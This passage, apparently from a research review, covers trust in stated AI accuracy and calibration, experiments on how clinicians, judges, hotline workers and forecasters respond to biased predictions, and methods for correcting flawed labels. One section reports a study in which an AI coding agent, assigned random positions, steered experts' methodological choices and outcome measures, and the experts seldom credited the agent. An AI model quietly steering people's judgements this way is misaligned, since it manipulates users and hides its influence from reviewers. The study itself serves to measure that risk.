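Other errors make little difference, such as a wrong reward for an answer the AI model almost never writes. Shang and colleagues therefore designed accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary ranking accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. A developer choosing a reward model from a public ranking can't assume the top-ranked one will work best, especially since Razin and colleagues found that the best choice differs between AI models.

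### Does a high stated accuracy increase trust?

People tend to trust a model more when they believe it is accurate. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites evidence for this link and uses people's estimates of a system's accuracy as an indirect measure of trust. But this link doesn't show how much a published score affects those estimates or people's decisions.

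*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes large randomized experiments on the accuracy figures that developers report from held-out data. The experiments measured trust by asking people about it and by counting how often they changed their own predictions to match the model's. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) studied stated accuracy alongside the confidence the model displayed in each prediction. The table gives their effect sizes, which are roughly the share of the variation in people's responses that each factor explains.

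| Response | Effect of stated accuracy | Effect of displayed confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that a prediction is right | 1.6% | 11.1% |
| Agreeing with the model | 0.7% | 0.3% (not significant) |
| Switching to the model's prediction | 0.8% | 0.5% (not significant) |
| Self-reported trust | 3.5% | 0.0% (not significant) |

Higher stated accuracy increased trust, but the effects were small, particularly on what people did. Displayed confidence had a larger effect on whether people believed a prediction, but it did not clearly change their decisions.

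Explaining an accuracy score better may not prevent unwarranted trust. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies could help people understand a system's stated accuracy, but that better understanding didn't necessarily lead them to rely on it more appropriately. An analogy could also make a score on a flawed label easier to understand without revealing that the label is flawed.

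Experience can correct people's trust in a misleading score if they learn the actual outcomes. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2019 study in which trust rose over time for systems that were at least 70% accurate and fell for less accurate ones. But experience is an imperfect guide. In an experiment with 364 participants, Šabanović, Kapadia and colleagues (2025) found that trust also depended on when errors occurred and how severe they were.

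The participants' incentives may also affect these results. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowd workers making decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described payment, 41 mentioned a base payment but no bonus. Someone who earns the same for a right or wrong answer has less reason to question a score than a doctor or a bank does.

### Does calibration increase trust?

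Nizri and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to a calibrated model. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people decided whether to approve loans and could earn bonuses for good decisions. Everyone saw 20 cases and learned the result of each. Calibrating the model cut its average calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans.

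Neither trust nor the correlation between people's decisions and the model's predictions changed significantly. This isn't surprising, because the original model's errors were hard to notice in 20 cases, too few to keep an estimated frequency from easily being off by 10 percentage points by chance. Participants also saw only predictions and results, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have responded to an advertised calibration score.

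Adjusting the displayed probabilities for how people perceive them had more effect. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people exaggerate low probabilities and understate high ones. With the settings Nizri and colleagues used, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. The researchers compensated by displaying more extreme probabilities. People's decisions then followed the calibrated model's predictions more closely, although they didn't report trusting it more. If the model's target were flawed, the same adjustment could make people follow the flawed predictions more closely too.

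People can learn to correct larger calibration errors. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI system's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the answer was right and then immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant.

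| Displayed confidence | Correct judgements in the first 10 trials | Correct judgements in the last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely mistake | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did about as well with overconfident or underconfident systems as with the standard one. They had much more trouble when the confidence was reversed. In that condition, 44% of participants were still at most 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other conditions.

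This is encouraging for calibration errors that people can see, but less so for flawed targets. The forecasts in the two-group example are reversed in much the same way, and their users may never learn the true outcome. If users get feedback from the flawed labels instead, the forecasts will seem reliable, and users will trust them more over time.

Other evidence on confidence figures is mixed. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, found that performance mattered most for trust, but accurate confidence figures helped maintain trust when performance fell. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions with AI help. Displayed confidence didn't strongly predict whether they switched answers, and the quality of the explanations mattered more. However, *Beyond the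 Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations made them more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### When the user knows something the model doesn't

Confidence figures can be hard to use well even when they are perfectly calibrated for the outcome. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) for people who combine an AI system's confidence with their own. They assume that a rational person who would act at some level of confidence would also act if both their own confidence and the AI's were higher. In some situations, no decision rule that fits this assumption gives the best results.

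Suppose a doctor and an AI system assess 400 patients, 100 in each cell of the table below. Each cell shows its patients' true chance of having a disease, and treatment is worthwhile if that chance is above 50%.

| | AI's estimate is 40% | AI's estimate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor thinks disease unlikely | 10% | 80% |
| Doctor thinks disease likely | 70% | 40% |

The AI system is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of the patients it gives a 40% estimate have the disease, as do 60% of those it gives a 60% estimate. The doctor's judgement is also informative, since the disease is present in 55% of the patients they suspect of having it and 45% of the others. But when the doctor suspects disease and the AI's estimate is 60%, both are often due to the same harmless symptom. The best policy is to treat patients only when the doctor's judgement and the AI's estimate disagree. A doctor following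 this policy would have to treat a patient they suspect of having the disease when the AI's estimate is 40%, but not when it is 60%.

With the payoffs used earlier, that policy is worth 50. Among policies that never withhold treatment in response to higher confidence, the best is worth 40. It treats everyone except the patients whom neither the doctor nor the AI suspects. Following the AI alone is worth 20, and following the doctor alone is worth 10. So the doctor can still benefit from the AI's estimates, but can't get their full value without using a rule that seems irrational.

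The proposed remedy is *human-aligned* confidence, meaning that the true chance of the outcome never falls when both the person's confidence and the AI's rise. Developers can achieve this by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. In the example, the AI would give estimates of 10% and 80% for patients the doctor thinks probably don't have the disease, and 70% and 40% for those the doctor thinks probably do. The doctor could then treat everyone with an estimate above 50%. But the system would need the doctor's opinion first, and developers would need records of the true outcome. If they used a flawed label instead, multicalibration would fit the estimates to that label at every level of the doctor's confidence.

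Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for this problem in 15,063 existing judgements by 471 people who had been told their AI advice was 80% accurate. The table gives AUROCs for four tasks, from best to worst aligned.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a city | 79.0% | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| Dating a painting | 72.7% | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Detecting sarcasm | 82.5% | 89.9% | 86.5% |
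| Predicting income | 77.3% | 80.0% | 79.9% |

AI advice helped people on every task, but people with AI did better than the AI alone only on the best-aligned task, and only slightly. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that alignment was the reason.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later tested the idea in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), using a card game with 703 participants. Participants guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 after seeing 21 of the cards. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI estimate and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When the first guess was wrong, people in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to finish with the best guess than people in the worst-aligned group.

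However, these groups also saw different evidence, which might have affected how they used the advice. A more controlled test kept the biased selection of cards that had produced the worst alignment and used multicalibration to change only the AI's estimates. This cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but people became only about 2 percentage points more likely to make the best guess. The evidence for that gain was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. Human-aligned calibration therefore seems to help, but its demonstrated benefit is small.

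### The missing experiment

No study described here shows people a good score computed on a flawed label and measures how much they trust the model, so the claim that such scores lead to unwarranted trust is an inference. The inference is reasonable for accuracy, because a score on the label can hide a large error and a higher stated accuracy increases trust at least slightly. It is weaker for calibration, because in Nizri and colleagues' experiments making a model better calibrated didn't increase trust, and they didn't test the effect of telling people about the better calibration.

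The closest experiment may be one that Jason Collins discusses on his blog. Researchers told participants that an AI model was 85% accurate and chose practice cases on which this was true, although its accuracy on the test set was only 66.5%. The 85% figure was misleading because the practice cases were unrepresentative, not because of any problem with the labels.

A direct experiment would also have to define "unwarranted". Hullman and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can call people's responses biased only if a rational person with the same information could have identified a better response. Someone who sees a score of 90% and has no reason to doubt the labels may be reasonable to trust it, even if the model is bad. To test whether people trust such scores irrationally, researchers would have to tell them how the labels were made and give them enough information to work out how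 much to trust the score.

For the field study *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) observed managers at a major US hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy, measured against labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations in practice. The managers began to question how certain the experts' labels were. In a later article, *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, the same researchers warn that leaders may be tempted to rely on the performance figures in sales materials.

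The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much trust the scores created, but it does show that practical trials can undermine that trust. The hospital could run such trials because its staff could compare the tools' output with their own expert judgement.

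## What do people do with biased predictions?

People who see a biased prediction might notice the bias, as the hospital managers did with their AI tools, or they might follow the prediction. Researchers have studied both responses among doctors, judges, child-welfare workers, forecasters and data analysts.

In most of these studies, the predictions are wrong for some reason other than a flawed target. But someone who gets advice on a single case can't tell whether an error came from the label or from the model, so experiments with systematically wrong advice are a reasonable guide to how people would respond to a flawed target, as long as the errors are about equally easy to notice. Errors that a model has learned from human judgements may be harder to notice, because its users may make the same ones.

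### Doctors and biased advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians from 13 US states to read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judge how likely each was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from an ordinary model, and some with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model always gave patients aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

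| Advice | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The biased predictions were clearly worse than no prediction. The explanations made little difference, even though they often highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have exposed the bias. The gap of about two points between the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

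These figures can also be used to roughly estimate what share of a useful model's predictions can be biased before it does more harm than good. Suppose a share b of the predictions are biased, the rest are ordinary, and clinicians respond to each kind as they did in the experiment. Without explanations, the average effect on accuracy is 2.9(1 − b) − 11.3b, which is negative once b exceeds about 20%. In practice, clinicians might become more suspicious of a model that was often wrong, or less careful with one that was usually right.

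Even a good model may not improve people's judgments. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. Confident predictions improved it, while uncertain ones reduced it. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also showed correlation neglect, treating the predictions as independent of their own readings although both came largely from the same image.

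An average can also hide harm to the best performers. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six readers are a small group, but the result makes sense, because a tool that is better than a typical reader at spotting difficult cancers may still be worse than the best readers, who would then miss more cancers by deferring to it.

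### Learning a model's bias

Doctors in these experiments could at least go back to their own judgement when the AI was absent. In a series of experiments with 1,401 people, Glickman and Sharot found that a model can change people's own judgement too (*How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements*, 2024).

In one experiment, people glanced at 12 faces and said whether, on average, they looked more happy or more sad. The researchers knew the right answers because they had made the faces by blending happy and sad expressions. The first group of participants was slightly biased, answering "sad" 53% of the time. A model trained on their answers said "sad" 65% of the time. New participants answered "sad" about 50% of the time before working with the model. They then did the task with the model, seeing its answer after giving their own and having the chance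 to change their minds. Their first answers, given before they saw the model's answer to the same question, were now "sad" about 56% of the time. People who worked with another person instead of the AI didn't become more biased.

The model could be more biased than its training data because a classifier usually picks the more likely label. If people call a certain kind of ambiguous picture sad 53% of the time, a model that has learned this perfectly will call every such picture sad. Reward models turn small preferences into large ones for a similar reason.

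This is one of the few experiments in which the model's labels were flawed, the researchers knew the truth, and people also did the task without a prediction. It supports the stronger claim that a prediction can be worse than none. But the task was trivial, and participants had little reason to resist the model's predictions. In another of the experiments, an accurate model made people's judgements more accurate, so people were learning from the AI in both cases.

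A similar process can damage the labels used to train a model. Companies often save time by having an AI system suggest labels, which people then check. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman et al., 2025) cites evidence that the mistakes left after such checks are more systematic than those people make when they label from scratch. People who have seen the same suggestion also tend to agree, which makes the labels look more reliable than they are. A model trained on these labels would learn the earlier AI's mistakes, and the usual checks on labels might not reveal them.

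### Child-welfare workers who ignored wrong scores

The best-known evidence of people resisting bad predictions comes from the Allegheny County hotline, where workers use a risk score when deciding which calls to investigate. For a time, a software fault gave the model wrong information about some families, so the score workers saw differed from the one the model should have produced. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied this period in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

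After the county introduced the tool, the workers' decisions moved closer to its recommendations. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They overrode some of the highest scores even though this required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the call and could look up the family's history, so they had ways to notice that a score didn't fit.

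In this study, a score counted as wrong if it differed from what the same model would have produced with the right information. The results therefore show that workers can notice bad inputs, but not that they can notice a bad target, because a correctly calculated score would also have predicted whether a court would later place the child outside the home.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined every kind of disagreement between workers and the tool. If the county had always followed the tool, it would have investigated calls about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than calls about White children. The workers' decisions reduced this gap to 9 points. The smaller gap shows that the workers were doing more than correcting software errors, though it doesn't necessarily mean that their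 decisions were more accurate. According to Zhang and Coston, interviews with child-welfare workers showed that their use of the tool depended on what they knew about a case, pressure from their organisation, and whether they thought the tool was predicting what they were trying to decide.

### Judges who departed from risk scores

Judges also often depart from risk scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines Virginia, which gave its judges a risk score for people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes. The score led judges to give higher-risk people longer sentences and lower-risk people shorter ones, but the researchers found no clear overall reduction in imprisonment or reoffending.

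Young people reoffend more often, so the score rated young defendants as high-risk, but judges often gave them shorter sentences than it implied. A researcher who looked only at reoffending would count this as a mistake. Many judges, however, think young people are less to blame for their crimes, and no prediction of reoffending accounts for blame.

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses a few facts about a person's age, charges and record to predict whether they will miss a court date or be arrested again. Raji and Liu (2025) explain in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that a single judge took part and saw the score only in even-numbered cases. Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed about 1,900 cases and found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

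In a later analysis of the same trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Automatically following its recommendations would generally have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble without it. They found this even though they measured success by recorded outcomes such as new arrests, which should favour a score designed to predict them. This suggests that following a prediction can be worse than unaided judgement, but the evidence comes from one judge, and the conclusion depends on how harmful one considers unnecessary bail.

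Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) similarly concluded, in their review *Man and Machine*, that risk scores in criminal justice have had at most modest effects on decisions about pretrial release and sentencing. Judges often override the scores. One reason to do so is that the scores are not very accurate. In the studies of pretrial tools that the review cites, AUROCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, and very few studies reported calibration. Judges can also see things the score leaves out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. But tiredness or a defendant's manner can affect judges, so overriding a score could make a decision better or worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence about which happens more often.

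### Forecasters with an overconfident assistant

A biased assistant can also be useful. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six quantities and events. Some used an AI assistant instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others used one instructed to be overconfident and to neglect *base rates* (how often similar events happen). A control group used an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

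Both assistants made people's forecasts between 24% and 28% more accurate than the control group's, but one unusual question strongly influenced this result. Without it, the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the biased one, so the bias probably did make the assistant less helpful.

The biased assistant may have helped because it gave people a lot of information about the topics, which they could use while discounting its confidence. This fits the earlier condition that a flawed prediction is worth having when its bias is smaller than the real differences it picks up. But the control group also had an AI assistant, so the experiment doesn't directly compare the biased assistant with no AI.

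People could also recognize the bias. Readers may become suspicious when told that an event is almost certain, but an assistant that has learned a common human mistake may sound sensible to them.

### Analysts who let an AI agent choose the target

In all these cases, someone had already chosen what to predict or measure. Analysts now often make that choice with an AI agent, a system that writes and runs code for them. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested how much the agent influences the choice.

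Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 specialists in *causal inference*, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. They all used the company's agent, Claude Code, to estimate how much an advice programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended expanding or ending it. The analysis included four choices between two defensible options, such as which statistical method to use. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

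On the four choices about method, the analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have done so about half the time by luck if the agent had no influence. A better measure of its influence is the difference between how often analysts picked an option when the agent favoured it (about 86%) and when the agent opposed it (about 14%), which is 72 percentage points. If nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent wanted, the coin flip that set the agent's position decided about 72% of the choices, and the analysts would have made the other 28% the same way regardless.

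The agent had even more influence on the choice of what to measure. Zhang and Coston report that 92% of the analysts chose the outcome measure their agent favoured. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the two options as crop yield per hectare and yield per dollar of operating costs.

The choice of productivity measure can decide the recommendation. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the cooperative's board wanted productivity to rise by about 3–4%. Suppose the programme increased harvests by 5% and operating costs by 4%. Yield per hectare would rise by 5%, enough to justify expanding the programme, but yield per dollar would rise by only about 1%, which would justify ending it. Both figures would be correct, and an analyst could estimate either very precisely.

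The experiment fits this example. When the agent argued directly for expanding or ending the programme, it shifted recommendations by only 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But the positions it had taken on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This suggests that an agent can affect a decision more by influencing how people measure success than by telling them what to decide, but Herdağdelen and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, so it needs confirmation.

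When analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A reviewer who read only these explanations would usually not learn that an AI system had influenced the choice of target.

Both options were defensible, so the study doesn't show that following the agent made anyone's analysis worse. IT之家 reports that analysts made serious errors in 55% of their analyses without AI and 6% with it, and that their median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the coin flips decided only what the agent favoured, and all 50 participants had an agent. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that the agents prevented many mistakes. An analyst could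 therefore be much better off with an agent and still end up with a target the agent picked.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick points out. This hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it is another reason to be cautious about the weaker results.

### Grading people against the flawed label

Many experiments could not detect even a large harm from a flawed target. Guerdan and colleagues raised this objection after reviewing 72 experiments in which people made decisions with the help of a predictive model. In 66 of them, the researchers assumed that the label was the same as the outcome of interest, that people and the model had the same information, and that decisions didn't affect outcomes. They counted a decision as correct if it matched the label.

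The school example shows what can go wrong. The grader's records are wrong about 40 of the 200 essays. Suppose some new teachers judge both long and short essays correctly 80% of the time. The school then gives them the model, and they follow it completely, so they pass every long essay and fail every short one.

| | Accuracy against the grader's records | Accuracy against the standard |
|---|---|---|
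| Teachers alone | 68% | 80% |
| Teachers who follow the model | 70% | 50% |

In an experiment that used the grader's records as the right answers, the model would appear to have made the teachers slightly more accurate, even though it had made them much worse.

The same experiment would misjudge teachers who ignored the model. These teachers would disagree with it on 100 essays. By the standard, they would be right on 80 of these, but they would match the records on only 48. The researchers might conclude that the teachers had *algorithm aversion*, an unreasonable reluctance to trust a model, and recommend training them to trust it more. Guerdan and colleagues found no experiment that tried to distinguish algorithm aversion from justified doubts about the target.

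A simple task with a known answer avoids this problem. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which people estimated the number of jellybeans in a picture. But because the label is exactly right and nobody's estimate changes the number of beans, the results may not apply to a court or a hotline.

Six of the 72 experiments looked at some of these complications. In one, Green and Chen (2021) found that showing people a risk score made them give risk more weight relative to other considerations, such as a defendant's liberty. A score can therefore do harm even when it predicts risk correctly, by drawing attention away from things it doesn't measure. None of the 72 varied how earlier decisions had affected the recorded outcomes, and none combined several problems.

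The review covers research up to 2022, so it doesn't include the newer experiments described here. The table applies the review's question to the main studies in this section.

| Study | People and task | Flaw in the advice | Comparison without advice? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians, diagnosis | Deliberately biased model | Yes | Accuracy fell by 11.3 points |
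| Agarwal and colleagues | 180 radiologists, chest X-rays | None by design | Yes | No average improvement |
| Glickman and Sharot | Volunteers, judging faces | Biased human labels | Yes | "Sad" answers rose from 50% to 56% |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Hotline workers, choosing calls to investigate | Wrong inputs | Before the tool | Workers followed wrong scores less often |
| Stevenson and Doleac | Virginia judges, sentencing | Recorded reoffending as the target | Before the tool | No clear fall in imprisonment or reoffending |
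| Public Safety Assessment trial | One judge, pretrial release | Missed court dates and arrests as the target | Yes | Little change in decisions |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 991 people, forecasting | Overconfident assistant | No, a weaker AI | Forecasts 24–28% more accurate |
| Herdağdelen and colleagues | 50 analysts, evaluating a programme | None, but randomly chosen positions | No, the opposite position | Choices shifted by 72 points |

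Only Glickman and Sharot combined a flawed label with a known truth and a comparison without advice. The court studies come closest to the real problem because their scores predict records that can differ from actual offending, but researchers had to judge the results using the same kind of records. The radiology experiment treated the judgement of a panel of expert radiologists as the right answer, so it would have missed any mistake that experts tend to share. There is good evidence that biased advice can be worse than none, but most of it comes from advice that was biased for some reason other than its target.

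### How repeated use changes the results

Someone who uses a model every day may come to trust it more, or may learn to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. They propose measuring four effects:

- the *global effect* compares people who always have the model with people who never do;
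- the *immediate effect* is what happens the first time somebody uses it;
- the *habituation effect* is how much the result changes once they are used to it;
- the *skilling effect* is how much using the model changes the decisions they make without it.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time without a biased model, 72% when they first use it, and 65% after they have come to rely on it. The immediate effect is −3 points, the habituation effect −7, and the global effect −10. A short experiment would measure only the immediate effect.

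Now suppose that relying on the model has also worsened the doctors' own judgment, so they are right only 70% of the time when it is switched off, a skilling effect of −5 points. A trial that switched the model on and off for these doctors would compare 65% with 70% and find only half of the real harm. The experiment with faces suggests this can happen, because people's own answers became more biased after they had worked with the model.

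Many studies compare the same person's decisions with and without advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), each clinician decided four cases, three with AI advice and one, chosen at random, without it. This is an efficient way to include a comparison, but habits formed with the advice may carry over to cases without it. Four cases probably leave little time for that to happen. The risk is greater in a trial that lasts months, such as the one in Dane County. Imai and colleagues found no sign that seeing the score in one case had affected the judge's later decisions, but they acknowledged that their test might have missed a real effect.

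Raji and Liu show how such an effect could make a trial misleading. They suppose that a judge wants to treat all cases consistently and follows the score only after seeing it in more than a share τ of past cases. If τ is 60% and the trial shows the score in half of the cases, the judge will mostly ignore it, and the trial will find almost no effect. If the court then shows the score in every case, the judge will always follow it. Nobody knows whether the judge in Dane County behaved like this, but the example shows that a small effect in a trial doesn't guarantee a small effect later.

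### What makes people follow or override a prediction?

These studies differ most clearly in whether people had another way to judge the case and a reason to use it. Hotline workers had heard the call, and judges had seen the defendant. Both had also used the tool before and were responsible for the result. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had plenty of information about each patient, but they had never used the model before and no real patient depended on their answer. The analysts had the data, but they couldn't tell from it which measure of success was right.

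People also override a prediction when they care about something it leaves out. The Virginia judges' leniency towards young people is the best example. Such overrides can continue even if the model becomes perfectly accurate, because people disagree with the choice of target.

The effort needed to correct a prediction also affects whether people catch its errors. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check what they believed were an AI system's readings of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Some only had to flag a mistake, while others also had to enter the right figure. Those who had to enter it flagged fewer mistakes and accepted more wrong readings. Paying a bonus for good work had no consistent effect. The target was sound, since the right figures were printed in the reports. Every group saw AI suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done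 better without them.

The strongest predictor of performance in that experiment was people's attitude to AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured in a separate survey a week earlier. Sceptics caught more mistakes and were more accurate, while people who liked automation accepted too many wrong suggestions. Since nobody can assign attitudes at random, some other difference between these people might explain the result. Sceptics might also do worse with a model that is usually right.

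Expertise seems to protect people from biased predictions less than one might expect. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents valued houses after seeing asking prices that researchers had altered. The prices influenced the estate agents as much as they influenced students, but the estate agents largely denied it, while the students admitted it. In the study of data analysts, neither experience nor trust in AI reliably changed how often people deferred to the AI agent, according to IT之家. Even those who had already taken a position were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the AI agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. The study had only 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

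People sometimes override predictions for reasons that have little to do with the case. Raji and Liu suggest that people may stop responding when a model flags more cases than they can handle, or after they have seen it make mistakes. They cite research on warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which a few bad predictions made clinicians tire of the alerts. Someone tired of alerts will ignore correct warnings as well as false ones.

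A high rate of overriding doesn't show that people are protecting themselves from a biased model. Suppose a model gives the wrong recommendation in 20 of 100 cases, and its users override 40% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones. Although they are four times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, they correct 8 mistakes and introduce 8 new ones, so they do no better than if they had followed the model every time.

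## How can a flawed target be found, corrected or used safely?

An organisation can't count on its staff to correct flawed predictions one at a time. Its other options depend on how much it can learn about the outcome of interest. If it has accurate measurements of that outcome for a few cases, it can check the model directly. If it knows only how often the label is wrong, it can try to correct for that. If it knows even less, it can act more cautiously, change what it shows people, or run a trial.

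### Checking a sample against a better measure

In the earlier two-group example, the model gave cases in group A a probability of 0.6 and cases in group B 0.3, while the true probabilities were 0.3 and 0.6. Someone with a better way to measure the outcome, such as a thorough medical examination, would need surprisingly few measurements to notice. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the standard formula for the number of cases,

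n = σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²,

where σ² is the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p), and Δ is the size of the error. The two constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real error. With an error of 0.3, about 20 cases from each group are enough. An error of 0.05 would take 36 times as many, or roughly 660 cases from group A and 750 from group B.

That check shows only that the forecasts are wrong. To show that they are worse than no forecasts for a user with a threshold of 0.5, the organisation must show that the true rate in group A, where the user acts, is below 0.5. The gap to detect is now the 0.2 between the true rate and the threshold, which takes about 40 cases from that group.

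The organisation must choose the cases at random, because a hospital that examines only the patients whose doctors were already worried learns little about the rest. The second measure must also be free of the label's flaw, and Coston and colleagues warn in their work on validity that it may not be. They describe the Allegheny County tool, which predicts whether a child will be removed from home. Children with higher scores were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury, so researchers argued that removal was a reasonable stand-in for harm. This is useful evidence, because hospitals and courts keep separate records. But a neglected child whom no adult reports or takes to a doctor may appear in neither set of records.

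### Combining a few good labels with many predictions

Good labels are expensive, and predictions are cheap. *Prediction-powered inference* combines them to estimate an average. The estimate that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose is

average prediction over all cases + average of (outcome − prediction) over the labelled cases.

Suppose a model passes 70% of 10,000 essays. A careful panel re-marks 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds that the model's pass rate on those 300 is 8 points too high. The school would then estimate that 62% of all the essays meet the standard. This correction works however bad the model is, as long as the re-marked essays come from the same population as the others and the model wasn't trained on them.

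The gain in precision can be small. If the model and the panel disagree on 20% of the essays, the margin of error is 5.1 points, versus 5.5 from the panel's marks alone. A later version of the method, *PPI++* (2023), adjusts how much weight the predictions get. With the best weight and a large pool of predictions, the share of labels saved is about R², the squared correlation between prediction and outcome. An R² of 0.5 halves the number of labels needed.

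In the two-group example, R² is only 0.09, and the correlation is negative. The best weight for the forecasts is about −1, so the method reverses their sign before using them. The original version, which always gives forecasts a weight of 1, would need 27% more labels than an analysis that ignored them.

Prediction-powered inference also corrects averages rather than individual predictions. The school can use it to learn that the model passes too many essays, but not which ones. Subtracting 8 points from every forecast would not reduce any bias towards long essays.

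### Correcting for known error rates

Sometimes an organisation has no good labels of its own but knows from other research how often the label is wrong. Let α be the share of cases without the outcome that the label wrongly records as having it, P(Z = 1 | Y = 0), and let β be the share of cases with the outcome that it misses, P(Z = 0 | Y = 1). If these rates are the same for everyone, a case with true probability p has a recorded probability of

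q = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q − α) / (1 − α − β).

Suppose doctors wrongly diagnose a disease in 5% of the people who don't have it and miss it in 30% of those who do. A model calibrated to predict diagnoses gives a patient a 44% chance of being diagnosed. The patient's chance of having the disease is (0.44 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.30), or 60%, so a clinic that treats patients whose chance of disease is above 50% should treat this one.

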